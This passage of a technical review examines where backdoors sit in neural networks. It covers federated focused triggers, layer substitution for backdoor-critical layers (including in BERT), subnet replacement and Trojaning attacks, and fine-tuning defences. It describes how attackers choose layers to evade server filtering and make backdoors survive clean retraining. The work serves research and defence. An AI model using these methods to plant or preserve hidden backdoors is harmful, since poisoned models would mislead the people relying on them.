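Arazzi and colleagues compared this trigger with three ordinary patches and with A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger but does not place it over the important part of the image. They used a ResNet-18 extractor and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (larger, with the same classes), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). In the 2024 experiments, three of the ten clients were malicious. *Let's focus*, the journal version (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026), repeated the comparison with one malicious client in ten, 1% poisoning and a server that used FoolsGold, a defence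 that gives less weight to clients whose updates look suspiciously similar.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary patches, 2024 | 13.3–19.3% | 11.6–13.5% | 7.8–9.7% | 4.1–5.4% |
| A3FL, 2024 | 31.2% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Focused trigger, 2024 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 86.5% |
| Three ordinary patches, 2026 | 1.0–2.6% | 1.7–2.8% | 1.2–1.4% | 0.5–4.7% |
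| Focused trigger, 2026 | 91.1% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 68.5% |

The focused trigger's average ASR was about 81% in the 2024 version. The journal version gives an average of around 80%, but its four main results average about 77%. The trigger lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Ordinary patches lowered it by up to 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and had a much lower ASR, the same poor trade-off that Coduri found with the white square. The journal version's clean accuracies and A3FL results are all identical to those from 2024, although the set-up changed. They may come from the earlier experiments, so the ordinary patches are the safer comparison.

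A further test separated the trigger's content from its position. A patch containing target-class features but fixed in a corner had an ASR of 32.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.8% on SVHN. Also covering the important part of the image with noise raised these figures to 40.0% and 23.4%. The full trigger, which puts the target-class features over that part, reached 91.1% and 72.1%. Hiding the original object therefore raised the ASR much less than replacing it with the target's features.

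### How much of the attack is a backdoor?

The focused trigger could push images towards the target class even if nobody had tampered with the classifier layers, just as a speed-limit sign pasted over the centre of a stop sign might fool a network with no backdoor. Both versions of the main comparison give the accuracy of a network without an attack but not its ASR for the focused trigger, so it is unclear how much of the 80% depends on the backdoor.

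Some other results make this concern more serious. On three of the four datasets, the ASR hardly changed when the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 50%. With a single attacker among 100 clients, the ASR exceeded 60% on every dataset. In the journal version, Arazzi and colleagues removed the attackers halfway through training, and the ASR had dropped by only 5% on average ten epochs later. They see this as evidence of a persistent backdoor, but a trigger that fools clean networks would produce much the same result.

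The traffic-sign results are evidence for the classifier layers. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from between 60% and 70% with one malicious client in ten to nearly 100% when half the clients were malicious. Many traffic signs share shapes and colours, so the trigger alone may not separate the target class from similar ones. Poisoned training of the classifier layers seems to have provided the remaining separation.

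The trigger is also easier to notice than a plain square. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, it scored 0.1346 on CIFAR-10, against 0.0015 for the square. A less visible version lowered the score to 0.0294 and still had an ASR of 82.2%. The trigger's position also depends on the image, so the attacker has to fit it to each picture and cannot put the same sticker on every stop sign.

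Arazzi and colleagues also tested the attack on medical images. Its main version had an ASR of 96.7% on retinal scans, 83.7% on slides of colorectal tissue and 77.1% on kidney cells. Coduri's low figures therefore show only that one small square did not work well, not that medical networks with frozen extractors are safe. But Arazzi and colleagues gave their attacker an unusually favourable position. The public data came from the same datasets as the clients' private data, so the extractor had already learned the target class, and the attacker could see the network's internal features. They acknowledge that the attack may work less well when the two kinds of data differ or when clients cannot see inside the extractor.

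### Why both results can hold

Freezing the extractor stops one trigger but not another because the head must change more when the extractor responds less to the trigger. Suppose a clean head does not respond to the trigger, and on a clean image the target class scores L points below the correct class. The attacker adds Δw to the target class's row of weights without changing the scores of clean images. For the trigger to work, Δw·δ must exceed L, where δ is the trigger's change to the features, so the length of Δw must exceed L/‖δ‖. If the extractor responds to the trigger a tenth as strongly, the head has to change ten times as much.

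In the toy network, the lead was 3 and the square raised the third feature by 2, so any head weight w above 1.5 was enough. If a frozen extractor raised that feature by only 0.1, w would have to exceed 30. The network would then also classify every clean stop sign whose third feature reached 0.1 as a speed-limit sign. Real features are rarely zero on clean images, so a head that amplifies a weak response to the trigger also amplifies ordinary variation. This could explain why the ASR rose only as clean accuracy fell in Coduri's experiments with head-only training.

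The focused trigger avoids the problem by making δ large and moving the image's features toward those of the target class. At its strongest, it moves them so close that even unmodified classifier layers misclassify the image. If the change is smaller, a modest adjustment to the classifier layers can complete the misclassification. Targeted Bit Trojan also starts with a trigger that produces a large δ, then changes the weights that turn δ into a score for the target class.

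The results for one defence that Arazzi and colleagues tested fit this explanation. The defence trains the extractor with blurred labels, so that the features of different classes are less distinct and the attacker has less to copy into the trigger. On house numbers, a slightly stronger setting reduced the ASR from 61% to 32%, while accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 93%. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, stronger settings also lowered the ASR, but accuracy fell more.

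## The case for testing each layer

Experiments on feature extractors and classifier layers give different answers about where to embed a backdoor. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor needed different layers for different tasks, and poisoned data could plant a backdoor in AlexNet's fully connected layers as a group but not in the last one alone. The third position treats this variation as the main finding and holds that neither part of the network is the right place in general. It holds that the layers that matter depend on the architecture and the trigger, and that an attacker or defender has to find them by measurement.

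The main tool for testing each layer is layer substitution, which Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) developed for federated learning in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*. In that setting, an attacker has a reason to change as few layers as possible, since the server may reject an update that looks too different from the others. The test itself needs only a clean copy of a network, a backdoored copy and some triggered images.

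### Swapping layers between two copies

The attacker trains the network on clean data until it converges, then trains a copy further on poisoned data. The two networks have the same layers in the same order. Their ordinary features should be similar because one started from the other, so the attacker can swap layers between them without wrecking the network.

Next, the attacker replaces one layer of the backdoored copy with the same layer from the clean copy and measures how far the ASR falls. For layer l, the loss is

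loss(l) = ASR(backdoored copy) − ASR(backdoored copy with clean layer l).

The attacker repeats this for every layer, starting each time from the complete backdoored copy, and ranks the layers from largest loss to smallest.

The last step goes in the opposite direction. The attacker inserts the backdoored version of the top-ranked layer into the clean copy, then adds the second-ranked layer, and continues until

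ASR(clean copy with the inserted layers) ≥ τ × ASR(backdoored copy).

The inserted layers are the backdoor-critical layers. The threshold τ is a number between 0 and 1, which Zhuang and colleagues set at 0.95.

In a hypothetical example, a network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and its backdoored copy has an attack success rate (ASR) of 98%. With a threshold of 0.95, the attacker stops once the clean copy's ASR reaches 0.95 × 98% = 93.1%.

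| Layer (invented example) | ASR of backdoored copy with this layer clean | Loss, in points | ASR of clean copy after adding this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 20% | 78 | 35% |
| Second convolutional | 60% | 38 | 88% |
| First fully connected | 90% | 8 | 96% |
| First convolutional | 97% | 1 | not added |

The critical layers are the head, the second convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. With a threshold of 0.8, the attacker would have stopped at 78.4% and listed only the first two. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure with that threshold in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, so their critical layers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

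Ranking the layers first greatly reduces computation. Zhuang and colleagues count 62 layers in ResNet-18, apparently because they treat each set of weights or biases as a separate layer. Four layers have only 15 possible combinations, but 62 have more than four quintillion. The ranked search needs at most two measurements per layer.

However, the search skips most combinations of layers. Suppose either of two layers can support the backdoor without the other. Replacing just one of them doesn't weaken the backdoor, so both rank at the bottom, even though inserting either one might have been enough. The final set of layers therefore suffices for the backdoor, but it may not be the smallest such set or the only one.

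### Which layers turned out to be critical

Zhuang and colleagues applied the test to several image classifiers and three language models. Their image data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes).

| Network | Trigger or task | Critical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Patch | First fully connected layer only |
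| ResNet-18 | Square, apple shape or watermark | Head and some convolutional layers |
| ResNet-18 | Image filter, as on Instagram | Three convolutional layers, not the head |
| ResNet-18 | Dynamic triggers made by a generator network | 17 layers, or 41% |
| Two-layer LSTM | Predicting words in Reddit posts | Only in the encoder |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Classifying sentences | Layers inside the transformer blocks, not the final linear layer |

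The percentages for ResNet-18 seem to be based on 41 sets of weights, excluding biases, and 20 of those sets would belong to batch normalisation. On that count, 9% of layers were critical for pattern triggers and 7% for the filter.

The formula z = Wφ(x) + b helps interpret these lists, because the last step of the test puts backdoored layers among clean ones. In the small network, inserting the first fully connected layer was enough to activate the backdoor, so the clean convolutional layers must already have responded to the patch and the clean head must have been able to produce the target class. The inserted layer turned the response to the patch into features that the head associated with that class. This explanation fits the AlexNet results.

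ResNet-18 has no layer between the extractor and the head that could do this. For patch triggers, the test selected the head together with convolutional layers. This corresponds to the row of the toy network where a third feature responds to the square and the head gives that feature weight.

The filter trigger corresponds to a different row of the toy network, the one with a clean head. If three backdoored convolutional layers are enough while the head stays clean, they must give filtered images features that an ordinary head already assigns to the target class. An attacker who generalized from the patch results and always changed the head of a ResNet-18 would change it unnecessarily for this trigger.

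The importance of the last layer in image classifiers does not carry over to every architecture. In BERT and DistilBERT, the critical layers included those that compute attention, mostly in blocks near the output. Transformers use attention to relate words to each other.

Zhuang and colleagues did find, however, that later layers were more likely to be critical, and they never found a critical layer among the biases. They suggest that early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which later layers combine into objects. In DenseNet and EffNet, two other convolutional architectures, the critical layers were again mainly convolutional layers plus one fully connected layer. Without testing, a reasonable guess for a patch trigger on a modern convolutional network is the head and some of the convolutional layers close to it.

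### The same network can give different lists

Moving the patch to another part of the image did not change the small network's critical layer, and repeated tests on ResNet-18 with different starting weights gave similar lists of critical layers. Changing the patch's shape altered which of ResNet-18's convolutional layers were critical, but the head was always on the list.

Zhuang and colleagues counted the critical layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under different training settings. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a larger effect.

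| Learning rate | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 40 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Slow, long training produced about twice as many critical layers as fast training. The researchers conclude that more epochs and lower learning rates both increase the number, but more epochs increased it only at the lowest learning rate. The architecture was the same throughout, so the list of critical layers also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoored copy.

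Test results can go out of date. In one federated experiment, an attacker who kept using the list of layers from the first round reached an attack success rate of only 37.9%, although Zhuang and colleagues describe the lists from different rounds as similar. Foroughi and colleagues found that the attacker lost little by repeating the test less often. Both findings could hold if the list changes little over a few rounds but substantially over a whole training run.

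### A layer with 98% of the weights

The clearest result, that the small network has a single critical layer, is weaker evidence about position than it looks. Zhuang and colleagues call the network a five-layer CNN and describe two convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, one pooling step and two fully connected layers. They do not mention padding, a border added so that a convolution keeps the image's size.

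Without padding, the two convolutions shrink a 28 × 28 image to 24 × 24, and pooling then reduces it to 12 × 12. Each position holds 64 values, so the first fully connected layer receives 9,216 numbers, and it has 128 outputs. The weight counts, excluding biases, are as follows.

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 3 × 3 × 1 × 32 | 288 |
| Second convolutional | 3 × 3 × 32 × 64 | 18,432 |
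| First fully connected | 9,216 × 128 | 1,179,648 |
| Head | 128 × 10 | 1,280 |

The first fully connected layer holds 98.3% of the weights, or 98.8% if the convolutions use padding. Swapping this layer is close to swapping the whole network, so it is unsurprising that the backdoor moves with it. The layer also has separate weights for every position in the image, so it makes sense that moving the patch made no difference.

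The test identified ResNet-18's head as critical for all three pattern triggers, even though the head is a tiny part of the network, so size cannot explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the network can attach a new feature directly to the target class only in the head. The ResNet-18 findings are therefore better evidence that a layer's position matters, although they do not single out one layer as clearly.

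### Critical layers can be left out

The backdoor can work without many of the layers called "critical". Zhuang and colleagues tested this indirectly by simulating an attacker who had identified the layers badly. When the attacker randomly left out 60% of the critical layers, the attack success rate still reached roughly 80%. Adding many unnecessary layers did not stop the attack either.

The experiment ran over many rounds of federated learning, and it is unclear from the description whether the attacker left out the same layers each time. If the choice changed from round to round, the attacker would eventually have poisoned every layer, and the result would be weak evidence about whether each was necessary. If the choice stayed the same, the poisoned layers must have been able to compensate for the ones left out. That would mean a layer that is critical in a single swap can become dispensable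 when the rest of the network has time to adapt.

Layers outside the list can still be useful to an attacker. In a comparison on a server that filtered suspicious updates, poisoning the critical layers of ResNet-18 gave an ASR of 90%, while poisoning the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers gave 46%. For VGG-19, the figures were 84% and 3%. In both networks, the test clearly found better layers than random selection did.

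Foroughi and colleagues point out that each layer learns to work with the outputs of the layers before it, so a layer from a backdoored network may not function properly between clean layers. They report that inserting backdoored layers often lowers both clean accuracy and ASR. A low ASR after a swap can therefore mean that the backdoor was elsewhere, or that it was in the inserted layer but no longer received the inputs it needed. Clean accuracy would help distinguish these cases because a mismatch should damage ordinary predictions too, but the ranking uses only ASR.

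The remedy is to freeze the clean layers and train the inserted ones a little longer on poisoned data. This helps an attacker, but it makes the procedure a weaker test of where the original backdoor was, because the extra training can create a new one in whichever layers the attacker chose.

A more basic difficulty for defenders is that layer substitution needs a matching clean copy of the model and examples of the trigger. Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually lacks both, unlike the attacker. Defenders could test networks they have backdoored themselves and assume that the results apply to the downloaded one, but this is risky because patch, filter and dynamic triggers differ.

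### The dispute over memorised examples

Research on memorisation gives reason to doubt that any behaviour is located in particular layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label. A network can reproduce these labels only by memorising the examples, much as a backdoored network learns labels that do not match the images. Earlier researchers had argued that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

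One of their experiments closely resembles the first half of layer substitution. They took a trained network and reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier stage of training. The networks learned most of the wrong labels only after the 30th epoch, so if one layer stored those labels, resetting it to an earlier epoch should have erased them. Resetting a single layer generally did not erase them, and resetting the final layers had little effect. The layers that mattered differed between ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and they were largely the same layers that mattered for correctly labelled images.

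In a second experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have kept that information. If the wrong labels do not come back, the test is inconclusive, because the retrained layer may have settled on a different solution.

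Zhuang and colleagues reply that the tasks differ because a backdoor links one trigger to one label, whereas memorising a set of hard examples requires more changes to the weights. This is reasonable, since the same patch appears in every poisoned image, while thousands of mislabelled images are unrelated exceptions. Their data also give the reply some support. Dynamic triggers, which vary more than a fixed patch, involved 17 critical layers in ResNet-18, compared with about four for a fixed patch.

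The order of training may matter too. Maini and colleagues mixed the wrong labels into the data from the start. In layer substitution, the network learns its ordinary task first and the backdoor afterwards, so the two copies differ only because of the later training. That makes the backdoor easier to isolate, but the result may not apply to a network that learned both together, as Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network did.

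The reply does not address the retraining experiment, which has no counterpart in layer substitution. If swapping a layer removes the backdoor, the network was using that layer, but the information it held may still be available elsewhere. The latent backdoor, for example, needs a head that recognises the target class, but a user can train that head on clean images alone.

A whole layer may also be too large a unit to test. Maini and colleagues removed individual neurons or convolutional channels until the network's prediction changed, which took 5.1 removals on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The important neurons and channels were scattered over several layers. The researchers also controlled where memorisation happened by reserving certain units for individual examples during training. On CIFAR-10, switching these units off cut accuracy on mislabelled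 training images from 99.3% to 3.1%, and on correctly labelled ones from 99.9% to 90.8%. The training method therefore partly determines where a network stores such examples.

### A middle layer, and the right neuron in it

Attackers were comparing layers well before layer substitution. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who has a finished model but not its training data. The attacker picks a neuron inside the network, designs a trigger that strongly activates it, and retrains the layers after it so that activating the neuron makes the model predict the target class.

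The choice of layer involves a trade-off. A neuron in an early convolutional layer sees only a small part of the image, so most of the trigger cannot affect it. An attacker who chooses a layer near the output has few layers left to retrain. Liu and colleagues tried several starting points in a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, from the input to the second-to-last fully connected layer, and got the best results in between. They also say that the best layer depends on each model's structure and weights, and Zhuang and colleagues later supported essentially the same position with a test.

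In many of the face experiments, the "middle" neuron was in the first of three fully connected layers. The attacker retrained only the layers after that neuron, so the convolutional layers did not change. In terms of which weights change, the backdoor is in the classifier layers, with a trigger designed to suit the extractor, as in Targeted Bit Trojan.

Comparing an inner neuron with the output neuron for the target class shows how much the retraining contributes. The ASR was 100% with the inner neuron, but with the output neuron it was 18.7% on faces from the original dataset and 39.7% on other faces. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in both cases. Targeting the output neuron leaves no layers to retrain, so the attacker relies almost entirely on the trigger's effect on the existing network. The low ASR is evidence that the inner-neuron attack succeeded mostly because of the changed weights, which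 was hard to establish for the focused trigger in federated transfer learning.

The choice of neuron within a layer also made a large difference. Liu and colleagues compared a neuron with strong connections to the preceding layer with one picked at random from the same layer. The strongly connected neuron gave an ASR of 91.6% on the original faces and a clean accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% and 57.3% for the random one. Using every neuron in the layer instead of one lowered the ASR from 86.8% to 53.4%. In the speech network, the number of neurons hardly mattered. A list of critical layers would not show the difference between the two face neurons, since both are in the same layer.

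### A narrow path through every layer

The last kind of backdoor runs through the whole network rather than sitting in one layer or group of layers. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed subnet replacement, which replaces a narrow path through the network, often a single channel in each layer, with a tiny network that gives a large output when the trigger is present and almost none otherwise. This path exchanges no signals with the rest of the network until the end, where its output adds to the target class's score.

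The attacker needs to know the network's architecture but not its weights, and does not test paths before choosing one. Qi and colleagues picked paths arbitrarily and ran ten attacks for each combination of network and dataset. The results given here are medians.

| Network | Dataset | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
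| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The ASR was above 99% everywhere, so looking for a better place did not make the attack more successful. The effect on clean accuracy, however, varied. One channel is a small part of a wide network like VGG-16 but a much larger part of a compact one like MobileNet-V2, where losing it visibly reduced clean accuracy. Some paths also contributed more than others to a network's ordinary performance, so an attacker who could test them might choose one whose loss reduced accuracy less, making the backdoor less noticeable.

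The path is itself a small network, so it can learn to recognise a trigger under varied conditions. Qi and colleagues showed examples of it responding to printed triggers at different distances and angles and in changing light.

Layer substitution would probably classify almost every layer of such a network as critical, because replacing any one of them with its clean version would break the path, and no small group of backdoored layers would restore it. Yet in VGG-16 the path takes up less than 0.05% of the network's capacity. The small convolutional network has only one critical layer, but that layer holds 98% of the weights. The number of critical layers is therefore a poor guide to how much of a network an attacker has to change.

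## Which layers keep a backdoor through fine-tuning

Subnet replacement creates a path through the network that gives almost no output on clean images. This should also help the backdoor survive fine-tuning on clean images, which mainly adjusts the weights that contribute to the network's output on those images.

### Weights that clean images do not use

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when the weight does. Most image classifiers minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c for an image of class c, where p_c is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With scores z = Wφ(x) + b, the gradient for the head weight that connects feature j to class k is

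(p_k − y_k) φ_j(x),

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. If feature j is zero on all clean images, the gradient is zero too, and clean training leaves the weight where the attacker put it.

The same can happen in the feature extractor. Most convolutional filters feed into a ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If a filter's output is negative everywhere in a clean image, the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so the filter's weights get no gradient. However, the filter is less protected than the head weight because full fine-tuning also changes the layers before it, and after enough training the trigger may no longer activate the filter.

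Real features are rarely zero on every clean image, but a weak response gives only a weak gradient. In the toy network, suppose the third feature is 0.1 on clean stop signs instead of zero, and its head weight w is 2.5. The network gives the speed-limit class a probability of about 6%, so the gradient for w is 0.006. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step lowers w by 0.00006. If nothing else changed, it would take about 17,000 steps to lower w to 1.5, where the yellow square stops working.

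Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those on silent features. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995. After 1,000 steps, w has shrunk by about 0.5%, from 2.5 to 2.4875. It would take about 100,000 steps to reach 1.5. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, makes decay about ten times faster at the common setting of 0.9, but w still shrinks by only about 5% in 1,000 steps.

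The gradient's other factor, p_k − y_k, is also small once a network classifies clean images confidently. Fine-tuning the network on images like those in its original training data therefore produces only small gradients for all of its weights.

### Five ways to retrain the same network

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), Min, Qin and colleagues compared ways of retraining a poisoned ResNet-18 on a small set of clean CIFAR-10 images. They used four attacks: a patch, a faint picture blended into the whole image, a nearly invisible pattern that differs between images, and a "label-consistent" attack whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. The table averages the results for all four at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

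| Procedure | What the defender trains | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 94.7% | 90% |
| Head-only training | The existing head | 94.4% | 91% |
| Full fine-tuning | All layers | 92.6% | 74% |
| New random head | All layers | 93.6% | 53% |
| New random head, frozen | The extractor only | 91.8% | 15% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | All layers, with a new head and an extra loss term | 93.3% | 0.4% |

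At these low rates, head-only training had no effect on the backdoor. At 10% poisoning or more (5% for the label-consistent attack), it brought the ASR below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Full fine-tuning also worked at high rates, though less well. At 5% poisoning, the ASR for the same four attacks averaged 46% with a new trainable head and 15% with a new frozen head, about the same as at lower rates. With Feature Shift Tuning, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.3% at poisoning rates of 10% to 30%, and clean accuracy was between 90.4% and 93.4%.

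The procedures that discard the old head give the best evidence of where the backdoor was. When a new head was attached and all layers were trained, the model still assigned half the triggered images to the target class. The new head was trained only on clean images, so the extractor must have given triggered images features that such a head associates with the target. Results varied widely between attacks. At a rate of 0.5%, the ASR was 7% for the nearly invisible pattern and 96% for the label-consistent attack.

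On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, retraining with a new head sometimes strengthened the backdoor. For one faint wave-like trigger, the ASR rose from 64% to 93%. In that case, the attacker's head had apparently relied less on the extractor's response to the trigger than the new head trained on clean images did.

Freezing the new head works better on CIFAR-10 because the extractor has to do all the adapting. A trainable head can adjust to the existing features, but a frozen random head can classify clean images correctly only if the extractor changes their features to suit it. Freezing the head lowers clean accuracy by almost three points and doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. The label-consistent attack kept an ASR of 65% at a 1% poisoning rate, and on GTSRB the ASR averaged 44% over a larger set of attacks.

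Architecture also affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. With a Swin transformer on TinyImageNet, training all layers with a new head was enough to reduce the average ASR to 1.9%. Freezing the new head reduced it to 0.01%, but clean accuracy was about nine points lower than with a trainable head.

### Separate features and tangled features

Min and colleagues explain the effect of the poisoning rate using two-dimensional plots of the features just before the head, with the blended picture as the trigger. At a rate of 10%, triggered images formed a group separate from clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together. The researchers conclude that a new decision boundary can separate the groups at 10%, but that the extractor has to change at 1%.

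This need not contradict the gradient argument, in which a separate trigger feature is the one most likely to survive, because triggered images can form a separate group without depending on silent features. Their features can differ from the target class's while using values that are active on clean images, and head-only training can then change the relevant weights. The success of head-only training at high rates suggests that these backdoors did not rely mainly on silent features.

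Weight decay is another possible explanation, because Min and colleagues trained the head alone at learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, which make decay 30 to 70 times as fast as in the calculation above. However, the same learning rates left the backdoor unaffected at low poisoning rates.

A backdoor can survive for two reasons. In the toy network, a backdoor that relies on a large head weight for the third feature survives because that feature is zero on clean images, so they give the weight no gradient. A square that turns (4, 1, 0) into (1, 4, 0) survives head-only training for the same reason as a latent backdoor, and tangled features resemble this case. The plots are only weak evidence for the explanation because reducing 512 features to two dimensions can distort the distances between groups.

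### A penalty for resembling the old head

Feature Shift Tuning starts with a new random head and trains all layers to minimise

cross-entropy + α⟨W, W_original⟩,

where W_original is the backdoored head. The inner product ⟨W, W_original⟩ multiplies each new weight by the corresponding old one and adds up the results, so it is large when the two heads point in the same direction. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Min and colleagues also keep the new head's overall length equal to the old one's, because otherwise the training could lower the loss without limit by enlarging W. As the new head turns away from the old one, the extractor has to move its features to keep clean images correctly classified.

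The penalty also changes the head weights of silent features, because its gradient for each head weight is α times the original weight and does not depend on φ. In the toy network, the third feature's original weight is 2.5. With α = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step lowers the new weight by 0.005, even if no clean image activates the feature. The new weight starts near zero, so it would soon become negative, and the square would then lower the speed-limit score. This calculation ignores the limit on the head's length. Min and colleagues emphasise the movement of the features, but the direct effect on the head may explain part of their success.

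In VGG-19, applying the penalty to the last layer alone failed to remove the backdoor. Applying it to all the linear layers lowered the average ASR to 6.2%, although some attacks still had a much higher ASR. The failure with the last layer alone fits the earlier results on AlexNet, where the fully connected layers also mattered as a group.

### Disagreement between later tests

The poisoning rate cannot be the whole explanation. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) fully fine-tuned a similar ResNet-18 after attacks with 10% poisoning. The ASR fell to 1.5% for a patch but stayed at 96% for the blended picture and 75% for the pattern that differs between images. Min and colleagues had found full fine-tuning effective against all three attacks at that poisoning rate, but they tried several learning rates, which may account for some of the difference.

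Feature Shift Tuning also did much worse in a newer comparison. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ResNet-18 with 10% poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after tuning was still 100% for the patch attack and averaged 40% over six attacks, whereas Min and colleagues had reported 0.01% for a patch attack at the same poisoning rate.

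A weaker penalty might explain this, since clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. But on GTSRB, clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points and the average ASR was still 36%. The method's near-zero results may therefore depend heavily on its settings, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose those settings by measuring the ASR.

Another method in the same comparison, FT-SAM, is full fine-tuning that looks for weights where small changes do not raise the loss. It left an average ASR of 2% on CIFAR-10 but 34% on GTSRB, where it had no effect against the patch. A ranking of defences on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict their ranking on another.

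### Does clean training always remove a backdoor in the end?

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved that it does under certain conditions. Let r be the share of poisoned training data and ε the distance from the best clean weights at which the defender is willing to stop. Stochastic gradient descent with a suitable, decreasing learning rate then needs

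r γ_p / (ε [r σ_p + (1 − r) σ_c])

steps. Here γ_p limits how quickly the slope of the backdoor loss can change, and σ_p and σ_c are the smallest curvatures of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two curvatures are equal, ten times as much poisoning requires ten times as many steps.

The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Each loss then has a single lowest point, and every downhill path leads to it. A silent feature breaks this assumption because changing its head weight does not change the clean loss.

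The theorem fits the head better than the feature extractor. When the extractor is frozen, cross-entropy is a convex function of the head's weights, and adding weight decay makes it strongly convex. But a decay of 0.0005 adds a curvature σ_c of only 0.0005, so the theorem's learning rate at step t, 1/(σ_c t), would start at 2,000, which is far too large to use. For convolutional layers the loss is not convex, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

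Wei and colleagues found, however, that backdoors in real networks can survive full fine-tuning. They tested four different backdoors and fine-tuned on all the clean training images, so that a shortage of data could not be the cause. At the fine-tuned weights θ₁, every backdoor except the patch still worked well. They also tested weights along the straight line from the original weights θ₀ through θ₁, up to twice the distance from θ₀ to θ₁. Beyond θ₁ the attack success rate dropped sharply with little harm to clean performance, so ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

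Their explanation assumes that the original weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss. Close to such a minimum, the loss at a point t of the way to θ₁ rises by about

(t²/2) dᵀHd,

where d = θ₁ − θ₀ and H is the matrix of the backdoor loss's curvatures. Going twice as far along the line quadruples the rise. If the loss is flat along d, however, it doesn't rise at all. An attacker can take advantage of this by training the backdoor into a flat region. When Wei and colleagues did so with the patch, full fine-tuning left an ASR of 26%, 33% or 71%, depending on how flat they made the region.

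This argument applies to the whole network and doesn't show which half keeps the backdoor. Wei and colleagues used it to build a defence that trains all layers on clean images but pushes only the linear layers away from their original values. The defence reduced the ASR for the blended picture to 0.2%. However, changing the head forces the extractor to adapt, as in Feature Shift Tuning, so this result doesn't show that the backdoor is in the head.

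Experiments by Li and colleagues help explain why some fine-tuning changes the weights enough to weaken a backdoor. They repeatedly updated a ResNet-9 on clean images, gradually rotating handwritten digits or shifting the colours of CIFAR-10 pictures. All three backdoors they tested faded over the updates, and larger changes in the data made them fade faster. New kinds of images cause errors, which make p_k − y_k larger and move the weights further.

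A higher learning rate had a similar effect but could greatly reduce clean accuracy. At a rate of 0.5, no backdoor kept an ASR above 50% after the first clean update, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 60% over 15 updates. Raising the rate to 0.5 and then lowering it within each update removed the backdoor in most cases and kept accuracy at 91%.

Contrary to the theorem, more poisoning made the backdoors last longer only up to a point. With still more poisoning, they lasted for fewer updates and eventually for none. Min and colleagues also found that heavily poisoned networks were easier to clean.

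### Removal methods from 2024 to 2026

Newer methods try to give the backdoor's weights a gradient even though the defender has no triggered images. Iwahana and colleagues look for the smallest change s to the features φ(x) that makes the head assign every clean image x to a given class. For the target class, this change is unusually small and resembles δ, the change the real trigger makes. They then fine-tune the network to give the correct label for both φ(x) and φ(x) + s.

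In the second case, the gradient for a head weight becomes (p_k − y_k)(φ_j + s_j), so the weight can still be corrected even if its feature is inactive on clean images. The method reduced the average ASR to 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The patch on CIFAR-10 remained the hardest case, with an ASR of 11%.

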